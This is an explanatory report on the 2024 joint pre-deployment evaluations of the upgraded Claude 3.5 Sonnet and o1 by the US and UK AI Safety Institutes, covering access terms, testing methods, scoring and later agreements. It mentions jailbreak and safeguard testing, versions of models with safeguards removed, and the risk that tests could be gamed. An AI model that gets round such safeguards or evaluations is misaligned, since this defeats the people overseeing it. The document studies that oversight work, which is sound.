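# How the US and UK AI Safety Institutes divided tasks and shared model access in their 2024 joint tests

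## The two institutes and what a pre-release test involves

In the last months of 2024, two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Safety Institute, jointly tested two AI models before the public could use them. One was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic. The other was o1, from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The institutes then published a joint technical report on each model. Official documents call this kind of pre-release test a pre-deployment evaluation.

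The institutes wrote a great deal about the tests but very little about how they worked together. Their reports label each result with the institute that obtained it but name no lead institute for biology, cyber or any other risk domain (a subject area of testing). The official announcements omit the text of the US institute's agreements with the two developers and the rules for approving a joint report. Readers have to piece together who did what from the technical sections, the developers' own documents and press reporting, which still leave some questions unanswered.

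The main events of 2024 were these:

- 1 April: the US and UK governments sign a memorandum of understanding on cooperation between their institutes (the sharing agreement).
- 20 June: Anthropic releases the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- 29 August: the US institute announces access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- 22 October: Anthropic releases the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- 19 November: the institutes publish their report on the upgraded Sonnet.
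- 5 December: OpenAI releases o1.
- 18 December: the institutes publish their report on o1.

### Two institutes founded a day apart

The British institute began with an existing team. The government announced the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 and made it permanent under a new name on 2 November, as the first AI Safety Summit closed at Bletchley Park, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Its parent body was a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

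Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a law firm's note, dates the announcement of the American institute to 1 November 2023. The Commerce Department planned to set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. Its job, according to the department's press release *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), was to evaluate the most advanced models and coordinate with similar institutes abroad, including the British one. It had no leaders until early 2024, when VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* reported that outsiders could not tell where its funding would come from.

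TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) put the British institute's public funding at £100 million, around ten times the American budget. The ratio is a fair rough guide, but the two sums are not directly comparable. The £100 million was the initial investment in the taskforce, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) also promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until 2030, as long as the need continued. The American figure was a maximum for a single fiscal year, given as "up to $10 million" in the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2024) showed that NIST took the money from its own research budget, which had just fallen from $890 million to $857 million.

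Staffing is harder to compare because the American announcements give names rather than a headcount. When Ian Hogarth became chair of the taskforce in June 2023, the whole British department had one AI researcher. By May 2024, according to UK AISI (2024), the institute had hired more than 30 technical researchers. The American institute's director was Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on AI policy at the White House. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers.

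Neither institute could stop a company from releasing a model. The British institute's founding paper describes it as "not a regulator", with no responsibility for release decisions, and states that its evaluations are not pass/fail tests. Kelly told an audience at a Washington think tank in July 2024 that "we're not a regulatory organization", according to the transcript of CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). TIME pointed out that the British institute could not legally compel developers to do anything. A developer could therefore decline to take part, which gave the institute a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it was testing. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, conceded to the magazine that this kind of relationship is hard to avoid under a purely voluntary system.

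In November 2024, the British institute's director, Ilott, and chief technology officer, Leung, reported in *Our First Year* that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory basis. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the American institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The funding gap between the two has narrowed but remains large. UK AISI now lists £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, while *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, gives CAISI a budget of $15 million, less than a quarter of the British figure even if a pound is counted as a dollar. According to the same memo, American developers still submit their models voluntarily.

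### What the testers receive

A pre-release test begins when a developer gives the testers access to a model. The testers do trial runs, then full runs, and pass their findings to the developer. The developer releases the model, and the institutes publish a report.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the program that uses them to turn an input, usually text, into an output. Training sets the values of the weights. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without its developer, so developers guard them closely. Under hosted access, the weights stay on computers run by the developer or its cloud provider, and testers send in questions and get answers back. Testers can learn a good deal this way, but they cannot inspect the model's internal workings, and their questions pass through someone else's computers. British officials asked for weights in 2023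 and then dropped the request.

Testers receive a snapshot of the model, which may differ from the version the public gets. According to US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the o1 snapshot lacked some of the protective measures planned for release and had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output. Staff adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but they warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher.

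Snapshots differ partly in their safeguards, the measures that make an AI system refuse or block harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets around them. The institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet on safeguards, biology, cyber, and software and AI development. They tested o1 in every area except safeguards.

### Trial runs and full runs

Some tests are question-and-answer exercises, but in many the model acts as an agent, which means the testers connect it to software tools and let it take many steps towards a goal. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of the tools and a record of everything done so far. The model replies with its next action, such as a command to run. The software runs the command in a sealed-off computer environment, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the agent finishes or runs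 out of steps.

In a typical cyber task, the agent must find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a target system. Scoring is easy because the agent either submits the right string or does not. The US institute allowed 100 messages per attempt on its cyber tasks.

Many things can go wrong in that loop for reasons unrelated to the model's ability, so staff at both institutes began with trial runs on a separate "development set" of tasks. They read through the results by hand and changed prompts or tools where they found a fault. The joint report on the upgraded Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives some examples. In the US biology trials, the agent kept mishandling special characters in its inputs, so staff altered the tool. In the UK trials, a Python tool was timing out because of changes to the institute's testing infrastructure, and the prompt left out the name of the machine under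 attack.

The British staff found those two faults only after a full run of the cyber tests. Correcting them raised the model's performance, so the institute suspected that further improvements were possible. In the o1 test, some problems remained after the first full run, so staff returned to the development set to work on them and then reran all the evaluations.

The institutes had to do all of this testing within what both reports call a limited period of access. In the US institute's machine-learning tasks, where an agent tries to improve another AI model, each model made five attempts at each of nine tasks. A single attempt could last up to ten hours, though most finished within four. The institutes acknowledged that users with more time would probably find ways to get better results from the models, so the scores are better read as minimum estimates of what the models can do.

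### Reading a score

The most common figure in the cyber results is Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. Suppose a model tries three tasks ten times each, and solves the first in all ten attempts, the second in two and the third in none. Its Pass@10 is 67%, because it solved two of the three tasks at least once. It succeeded in only 12 of its 30 attempts, so its average success rate, which the reports call Pass@1, is 40%.

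The upgraded Sonnet's results on Cybench, a public collection of 40 cyber challenges, show the same effect on a larger scale:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass@10 | 13 of 40 tasks solved at least once | 32.5% |
| Pass@1 | 106 of 400 attempts successful | 26.5% |

The model solved eight of the 13 tasks on every attempt. It solved a harder one, "Delulu", which had taken the first human team 75 minutes, in two of ten attempts, but that task counts equally toward the 32.5%. The gap between Pass@10 and the average success rate was wider for o1, at 45% versus 35%.

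The institutes justify counting this way by arguing that an attacker can often check at once whether an attempt has worked, and try again if it has not. That is reasonable for a break-in, but it makes the figure easy to misread. The official summary for general readers, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, gives the 32.5% as the share of tasks solved but does not mention the ten attempts.

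The testers also gave the same tasks to publicly available reference models so that they could compare scores. For the upgraded Sonnet, these were the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. The best reference model reached a Pass@10 of 35% on Cybench, or 14 tasks. US AISI and UK AISI recognised that a difference of one task is well within measurement error.

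The institutes said they had tuned their agents to work well with the two Sonnet models, so any lead those models had over OpenAI's might come partly from the tuning. They accepted this because they wanted to know whether the new model could do more harm than models already available, and for that purpose overstating its advantage is safer than missing it. The tuning also makes the figures unsuitable for ranking the two companies' products.

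### Findings, release and publication

The institutes gave the developer their initial findings before each release, and the developer was free to decide what to do with them. Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* noted that the announcement of the US access agreements specified no consequences for a company that disregarded the results.

The developer then released the model, and the public report followed: 28 days later for the upgraded Sonnet, 13 days later for o1. (One passage of the Sonnet report puts the model's release on 10 October. The introduction has 22 October, and the same date is built into the model's technical name, so the earlier one looks like a slip.)

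The UK institute withheld its biology findings on the upgraded Sonnet from publication. Ilott and Leung wrote that, in general, the institute could not release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. Both joint reports carry a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as a sign that a model is safe or fit for release. The scientific reason, Irving told TIME, was that evaluations were not yet good enough to rule out every risk with confidence. With the access the institute then had, some of the experiments that might help could be run only inside the companies.

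## How Britain obtained access to unreleased models, from 2023

Britain's access to unreleased models began with a meeting at 10 Downing Street in May 2023, when the future institute was a month-old task force. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of three AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to TIME, he persuaded each of them to let British officials test their company's latest models before release. No other government had such an agreement at the time.

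Sunak (2023) made the deal public on 12 June in *PM London Tech Week speech*, saying the companies had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Early access need not mean access before release, and priority access might only mean getting access ahead of others.

Downing Street had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details, so a small team there still had to work out what the companies had promised. The promise could have meant handing over the weights, putting a copy of each model on government computers secure enough for questions about nuclear secrets, or only providing a link to a model that stayed on the company's machines, where the company's staff could watch the tests.

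### The request for weights

British officials asked for the weights, and the companies refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. A company that gave its weights to one government would also find it harder to refuse other governments, including undemocratic ones.

The Financial Times first reported the talks at the end of September. Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies’ Technology* (2023) summarised the story, and Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit* quoted an Anthropic spokesperson, who warned of "significant security implications". The company preferred to offer the model through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model and receive its answers. A source close to the talks denied that the companies were being obstructive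 and said nobody yet knew how to provide the access Britain wanted.

Officials realized that they could run the tests they had in mind through a chat interface and dropped the request. Some conceded in private that they should never have made it. They had decided that good relations with the companies mattered more than winning the argument.

Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the AI Safety Summit, told MPs on 8 November 2023 that Britain was "not asking at this stage" for full weights because it needed a model only in the form that the public would have (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He did not mention that officials had already asked for full weights.

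Clifford gave MPs a rule for deciding how much access a test needs. If a company will offer its model as a chatbot, governments should be able to test it as a chatbot. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, testers should be able to do the same. If anyone will be able to download the model, testers should be able to test the full model.

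The rule suits ordinary misuse but is less useful if someone steals the weights or finds a new way around the safeguards after release, because that person could use abilities that the public version had hidden from the testers.

During 2024 the institute's staff came to want more access than the public would get. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a blog post by the AI Security Institute, sets out their requirements. They asked for a "helpful only" version of each model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests. They also wanted to switch the safeguards on and off, fine-tune the model, talk regularly with the company's own testers, and see those testers' results. A developer can provide all of this without handing over the weights, but it has to agree to each item.

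The staff also needed time. Their quickest automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. The most thorough tests, in which experts probe a model by hand, could take several weeks. To save time, the staff designed the tests and drafted the reports before a model arrived. They were also considering doing most of the work on a "proxy", an earlier model similar enough to the one due for release.

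### The no-logging compromise

Britain had settled for hosted access, which left a risk that companies would snoop on its tests. Some researchers feared that a company able to watch the tests could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. TIME reported a compromise in which the companies would keep no logs of the institute's tests on their servers and would not require individual testers to identify themselves, while the testers would put no classified information into the models.

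The ban on logs protected the test questions, because the institute ran its automated tests on one model after another and a company with a copy could have prepared for the next round. The institute kept its methods confidential for the same reason, citing the risk of manipulation in its February 2024 evaluation approach (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

Clifford described the guarantee more narrowly to MPs, saying that under "logging-free access" the institute's inputs "would not be used in any future version of the model". A company could keep that promise and still store the questions and let its staff read them. The government has not published the access agreements, so it is unclear whether the companies promised to keep no logs or only not to train models on the inputs.

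Anonymity probably protected the testers, some of whom were national-security officials. It would also have stopped a company from using a tester's speciality to guess the subject of a test.

The rule on classified information kept state secrets off private computers, but it made the tests less direct because testers had to use stand-ins. Irving told TIME that testers can ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, since a model that gives detailed experimental advice on the first can do so on the second. That is plausible for general laboratory skill but less certain where the danger lies in a particular fact. The institute's staff wrote in *Early lessons* that they had to validate such stand-ins carefully.

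The rule also weakened the main argument for government testing. Clifford had told MPs that private companies could not test properly for national-security risks because they did not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats. Officials with that knowledge could use it to choose good substitute questions, but they could not ask the model the real ones.

Hosted access has other limits that an agreement can ease but not remove. The institute cannot see for itself whether a company is keeping logs, and it cannot go on testing if the company cuts the connection. In January 2025 TIME judged that the institute also lacked the equipment and expertise to study weights for signs of danger, but Irving told the magazine that the institute would ask for them again, "more intensely, if we need that access."

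The institute also had to protect the companies' secrets. It split its staff into groups, each with a list of named members, and gave each group only the information its work required. Every main AI company and every pre-release test had a code name.

### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley Park

The summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 added a second, broader commitment, and people have disagreed since about what it was. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called it a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". The UK government's press release of the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, called the result a "ground-breaking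 plan".

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, lists the governments and companies present. They "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating to test the next generation of models, and acknowledged that tests should take place before and after release. But the statement contains no promise by any company to give the British institute a model, and no deadline or procedure for doing so.

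One passage gives governments a growing role in seeing that outsiders test models "developed within their countries", working with other governments "as appropriate". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are American companies, so on this reading their models were primarily a matter for the US government. A later clause preserves governments' responsibility to protect their citizens wherever a model is in use, which gave Britain an interest in the tests but no right of access to the models.

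Clifford read more into the statement than its wording supports. When an MP asked whether the developers had agreed to provide full access, he referred her to the statement and said they had agreed to access "consistent with pre-deployment testing" for extreme national-security risks. The published version does not mention access. He acknowledged that the agreement was non-binding and that, in theory, the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

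He also told the committee that Britain was still negotiating access agreements with the three companies that had made the June promise, and that these were very complex documents because of the commercial and security interests involved. By the end of 2023, then, Britain was relying on three separate arrangements:

| Arrangement | Companies | Public record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promise of June 2023 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | One sentence in Sunak's speech |
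| Individual access agreements, under negotiation in November 2023 | The same three | Brief descriptions by Clifford |
| Bletchley statement of November 2023 | Nine, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one | Full text, with no promise of access |

The institute described Bletchley in two different ways within a week. In *AI Safety Institute*, a progress report of 5 February, Hogarth (2024) wrote that companies had "agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". The evaluation approach of 9 February was closer to the original and said that countries and companies had recognised "the importance of collaborating on testing". It also explained that the institute chose models by estimating how likely they were to have harmful abilities, based partly on the computing power used to train them, and by considering how widely they would be available.

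### Who had given access by spring 2024

Hogarth's report also announced that pre-release testing had begun "on models from leading AI companies", without naming any. Two days later, the press reported the companies' doubts about the tests. *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) relayed a Financial Times report that they were pressing the institute to move faster and explain what its tests were for. They wanted to know how long the tests would take and, according to Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*, what the institute would do if it found a flaw. The government replied, according to MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*, that it would share findings "as appropriate" and, if it found risks, would expect the company to act on them before launch.

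In April, POLITICO reported that the institute had not received most of the access it was promised. OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models, and four people close to the matter said neither company had let the institute test them first. Anthropic had released its latest models in March, also without a pre-release test by the institute. According to a newsletter summary of the report by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, only Google DeepMind had given the institute a model before release.

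Executives from two companies explained their reluctance to POLITICO. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said his company was working with the British institute on how government testing might operate, but that "pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement." The disputes over weights and logs, and the open question of how long a test should take, partly support his view. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to the number of governments involved. He argued that companies could not go through separate procedures in every country, and said Meta's "principal relationship" was with the American institute. The American institute had no access agreements yet, so his preference meant less testing in the short term.

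The British government's account was more positive. Shortly before the Seoul summit in May, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan told the Commons that the institute was "testing both pre and post deployment", according to Parallel Parliament. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published on 20 May, described "real engagement" from the leading companies on pre-release testing. But the only completed test it mentioned, which the Chancellor had already announced in the Budget, was of an unnamed frontier model.

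That model may well have been Google's Gemini Ultra, which the Financial Times had named in February as an unreleased model the institute was testing. TIME presented the test as news in January 2025, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. Two of them said the institute had found no significant risks that were not already known.

These accounts can both be true. Donelan's statement was true if the institute had tested even one model before release, and POLITICO had allowed for one, from Google DeepMind. POLITICO's report holds up well, since nothing the government published that spring identified a second company.

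It is harder to tell whether the other companies broke their word. Meta was not part of the June 2023 promise, and the Bletchley statement did not oblige it to hand anything over. The case against OpenAI and Anthropic is stronger because, if TIME's sources are right, their chief executives had agreed in Downing Street to provide pre-release access. In their defence, the public wording was only "early or priority access", and the companies were still negotiating the detailed agreements five months later.

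Access improved after the Seoul summit. Within weeks, Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's June release. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch.

### Voluntary access since 2025

The Labour government elected in July 2024 planned a bill that would have obliged companies to honour their voluntary agreements on pre-release testing, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Technology Secretary Peter Kyle said in November 2024 that he would legislate within a year. The bill was delayed, and Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons technology committee, warned that ministers might be holding it back to stay aligned with the Trump administration. In May 2026 the institute still had no regulatory power, as The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers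 lurking in AI* (2026) reported.

Meanwhile, ministers signed agreements with developers that covered much more than testing. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic had agreed in February 2025 to help transform public services.

Cooperation on testing deepened in places. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that in autumn 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI said they were working with the British and American institutes to strengthen the companies' safeguards, and that the government described the access they had provided as deep. UK AISI now advertises "privileged access" to companies' approaches to development, but The New York Times found that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained.

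Britain's access reached its high point in April 2026, when its institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Anthropic had kept the model from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In August, Sandle reported for Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others were still giving the institute access to models before release under voluntary agreements.

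A month later, on 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners. The Financial Times reported that the British institute had not received the model beforehand, although comparable American organisations had. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that Anthropic had given no public explanation.

The Financial Times called this the first time that a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch, but POLITICO had named Anthropic's own March 2024 models as an earlier case. In 2025, a dispute also arose over whether Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute before releasing it.

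British officials suspected that American companies were aligning themselves with the Trump administration. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review the most advanced models in future. Clegg had said in 2024 that he preferred a similar arrangement, and the Bletchley statement had not ruled it out.

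## From passing on results to separate American access, April to September 2024

In the spring of 2024, the US institute could not have reviewed new models by itself because it had no access agreement with any developer. The quickest way for its staff to learn about an unreleased model was to ask their British colleagues. By September, both institutes were getting early access directly from OpenAI.

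### The sharing agreement

Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed the sharing agreement on 1 April. The main public source for its terms is a summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), which came out the next day. According to the summary, the institutes intended to:

- develop a shared approach to testing models, including methods, infrastructure and processes
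- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model
- collaborate on technical research
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information about all their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts"

The governments used the verb "intend" throughout, which is not binding. They planned one joint test, on a model already available to the public, so the institutes would not need a developer to give them anything before release.

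Of the items in the list, contracts mattered most for pre-release tests. The UK institute's access depended on agreements with individual developers, and each developer could specify in its agreement who else might learn about its model. These agreements could limit what the US institute saw, even though it was not a party to them.

If a company gives the UK institute two weeks of hosted access, British staff have their test questions, the results and a temporary connection to the model. The institute wrote the questions, so the company has little claim to control them. The results describe an unreleased product, and the company may well want them kept confidential. The connection leads to the company's computers, and lending it to a foreign agency without permission would probably breach any carefully drafted contract. The British government has not published its contracts, so a particular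 company may have allowed more sharing.

UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* lists four things the institutes had agreed to do, and one is to "share model access". Those words are missing from the British summary and from the American press release, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The press release said only that the countries would share technical research and information about the capabilities and risks of models. When Donelan reported the agreement to Parliament on 16 April, in a statement published as UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), she used the summary's phrase, an "interoperable programme of work".

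"Share model access" could mean that one institute would let the other use its connection, that each would help the other get access from developers, or, loosely, that they would share findings. The documents on the 2024 tests do not describe either institute giving its access to the other. In June the UK institute passed on results, and by September OpenAI had given both institutes access directly. The phrase is therefore poor evidence of what happened after April, though it is evidence of what the UK institute hoped for at the time.

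Donelan told Reuters in a joint interview with Raimondo that the two sides were "dividing and conquering and really specializing", according to Insurance Journal's *US, Britain Announce Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Safety, Testing* (2024). She was in a hurry because she expected the next models very soon and thought they would be much more capable. The published interview does not list who would specialise in what. Specialising saves time only if each institute can see the other's findings, so the plan depended heavily on what the developers' contracts allowed.

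### The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The first documented use of the agreement on an unreleased model came in June, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic wrote in its *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, a technical document published with the model, that the UK institute had tested "a near-final model" and had "shared their results with the US AI Safety Institute". Anthropic did not mention any American access to the model.

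Anthropic wrote that the UK institute had shared the results "as part of a Memorandum of Understanding", which the partnership between the two institutes had "made possible". This memorandum could be the April agreement itself or a further one signed under it. The April agreement is more likely, because the only source Anthropic cited was the American press release about it. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* also attributed the sharing to the institutes' collaborative agreement.

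Whatever its terms, the UK institute's contract with Anthropic evidently did not stop it from sharing the results with the US institute. Anthropic disclosed the sharing on the day of the release, so the company presumably had no objection.

This may have been an easy case for sharing, because the new model stayed below all of Anthropic's thresholds of concern. A developer would have had more reason to object if its model had come close to one of them. Anthropic's safety policy did not require a full round of tests, because the model had not passed the policy's threshold of a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computing power). The company tested it anyway, citing voluntary commitments to the White House, the G7 and the Seoul summit. The tests covered cyber, autonomous abilities, and chemical, biological, radiological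 and nuclear risks, and Anthropic concluded that the model posed no risk of catastrophic harm.

Anthropic did not disclose what the UK institute had tested, how long it had the model, what it found, or whether the Americans received the full results or a summary. On 21 June, Hersey (2024) reported in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, for the regulatory news service MLex, that the UK institute planned to publish part of its results at some point. He understood that Anthropic's model was only the second that any developer had submitted to the institute, after one from Google DeepMind.

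Receiving results let the US institute's staff learn about an unreleased model without negotiating a contract or building their own tests. But they could not rerun a task or ask the model a follow-up question, and they would have had trouble telling a weak model from a faulty test. In the autumn, for example, the British staff discovered only after a full run of their cyber tests that a tool had been timing out and that the prompt left out the name of the target machine. Anyone who had seen only the scores from that run would have underestimated the model.

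Everything the US institute received also depended on decisions by Anthropic and the UK institute. Anthropic decided whether to give the UK institute the model, the UK institute decided what to test, and their contract could limit what they shared with the US institute.

### The American agreements of August 2024

OpenAI was the first to say publicly that this would change. McKay reported in *OpenAI to Provide Government with Early Access to Next Foundation Model* that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced a coming agreement to give the US institute early access to OpenAI's next major model. McKay compared this to the priority access OpenAI had already promised Britain.

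On 29 August, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced a separate memorandum of understanding with each of two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST called them the first agreements of their kind between the US government and industry. The announcement runs to a few paragraphs, does not reproduce the memoranda and leaves most practical questions open:

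| Question | What NIST disclosed |
| --- | --- |
| Which models? | "Major new models", with no definition |
| When does access begin and end? | Before and after public release, with no notice period or minimum length |
| What is the access for? | Joint research on evaluating capabilities and risks, and on ways to reduce the risks |
| Does it include weights, or versions without safeguards? | Nothing |
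| Who receives the findings? | The company gets feedback on possible safety improvements, in collaboration with the UK institute |
| What must stay confidential? | Nothing |
| Who may publish? | Nothing |
| May the US institute pass on results or access? | Nothing |

Without a notice period, a developer could have sent over a model the afternoon before its launch and still given access "prior to" release. That would have left too little time for even the UK institute's quickest tests, which took a week or two including checks and reporting.

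The announcement offers indirect evidence about whether the US institute could pass results to the British. NIST planned to give the companies feedback "in close collaboration with its partners at the U.K. AI Safety Institute". The two institutes could hardly agree on how a company should improve its model without discussing what they had found, so the memoranda probably allowed the Americans to share at least some results. It is unknown whether the Americans could also have let British staff use their access. This mattered less by then because the UK institute had its own arrangements with both companies.

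The memoranda were not legally binding, Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. FedScoop pointed out that they still went further than the voluntary safety commitments 16 companies had already made to the Biden administration, because they provided for officials to examine the models. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who in April had stressed how difficult pre-release testing was, was now more enthusiastic. He wrote that the work with the US institute would build on the British test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

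### Early access to o1

Two weeks later, on 12 September, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of a new series of models that spend longer reasoning before they answer. In the announcement, the company wrote that it had "recently formalized agreements with the U.S. and U.K. AI Safety Institutes" and had given both early access to "a research version of this model" (OpenAI, 2024). It called this a first step towards a process for testing future models before and after release.

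The British agreement is the more surprising part of that statement, because OpenAI formalised it only around the time it signed with the Americans, well over a year after Altman's promise to Rishi Sunak.

OpenAI did not explain what a research version was or how it differed from the public model, and it gave no dates. If access began after NIST's announcement on 29 August, the institutes had the model for at most 14 days before its release, barely enough for the quickest British tests and their checks. They may have had longer, since a company can share a model before the paperwork is finished. OpenAI's announcement contains no findings from either institute. It does include the company's own safety results, such as a score of 84 out of 100 on one of its hardest jailbreaking tests, against 22 for the earlier GPT-4o.

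This was probably more a trial run than a full evaluation. OpenAI described its value as "helping to establish a process", and the institutes published their joint report on the finished o1 three months later. By then each institute had its own tests to run, which NIST's summary of the report described as "separate but complementary".

The three cases of 2024 in which both institutes learned about a model from OpenAI or Anthropic before its release, and for which the documents are clear about who had access, look like this:

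| Model | UK institute | US institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June | Tested a near-final version | Received the British results |
| o1-preview, released in September | Early access to a research version | Early access to a research version |
| o1, released in December | Ran its own tests | Ran its own tests |

### Separate agreements or a single one

NIST's announcement gives no reason for making separate American agreements, but the people involved offered some. Altman posted that it was "important that this happens at the national level". Jackson took this as a criticism of a Californian AI safety bill, which carried penalties and had just passed the state legislature, so Altman may have had the state government in mind more than the British one. Nick Clegg of Meta had said more plainly in the spring that he preferred to deal with the American institute.

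The companies also had a commercial reason for separate agreements. In the dispute over weights, they had worried about setting a precedent for other governments. Separate agreements let a company set different terms for each government. It can give the US institute a version without safeguards and the UK institute the ordinary one, or impose different publication rules, and neither institute has to know what the other obtained.

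The US government had its own reasons to deal directly with the companies. TIME wrote in January 2025 that the US institute might be better placed than the British one to take the lead, because it could secure access on its own if necessary, whereas Britain had little jurisdiction over the most powerful AI companies. In October 2024, the Biden administration also told the US institute to work with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, on classified evaluations. That work would have been awkward to do under a contract shared with another country, even a close ally.

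Another argument for separate access is scientific. Each institute can run its own tests, and a fault in one set is unlikely to appear in the other. If their results differ, both can test the model again.

The main argument for a single agreement is that it would have saved time and effort. A developer would have negotiated once, set up access once and answered one set of questions, which would have partly addressed Clegg's complaint about separate national procedures. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, a 2026 commentary from the Washington think tank CEPA, raised the same concern on a larger scale and warned of a patchwork of overlapping tests as more governments founded institutes. A single agreement could also have solved the problem of contracts, because one set of confidentiality rules would have let staff at the two institutes compare everything they saw without checking what each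 developer had allowed.

Its weakness is that both institutes would have depended on the same agreement. If a company had withdrawn, or the two governments had fallen out, both might have lost access. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the UK institute, told CEPA that he doubted any single outside evaluator could set global standards. With only two institutes, a second opinion seems worth the extra work of a second agreement, provided that both agreements let the institutes share their results. The published descriptions do not make clear whether they did.

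### The American agreements since 2024

The August memoranda are no longer in force in their original form. On 5 May 2026, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the US institute, now called CAISI, had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST also said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identified those partnerships as the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI therefore had agreements with five developers, up from two.

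NIST disclosed more about the testing this time. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other parts of the government could take part and gave feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts. The agreements also allowed tests in classified environments, so American testers may be able to give a model secret material directly, which the UK institute had agreed not to do in its early arrangements.

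The announcement still contains no notice period and no rules on publication or on sharing results abroad. It also does not mention the UK institute, although the 2024 announcement had given it a role in the feedback to companies. That omission alone does not prove that cooperation had stopped. CEPA's commentary later that year quoted Bradley calling the partnership between the two governments "very robust", which he attributed to Britain's place in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

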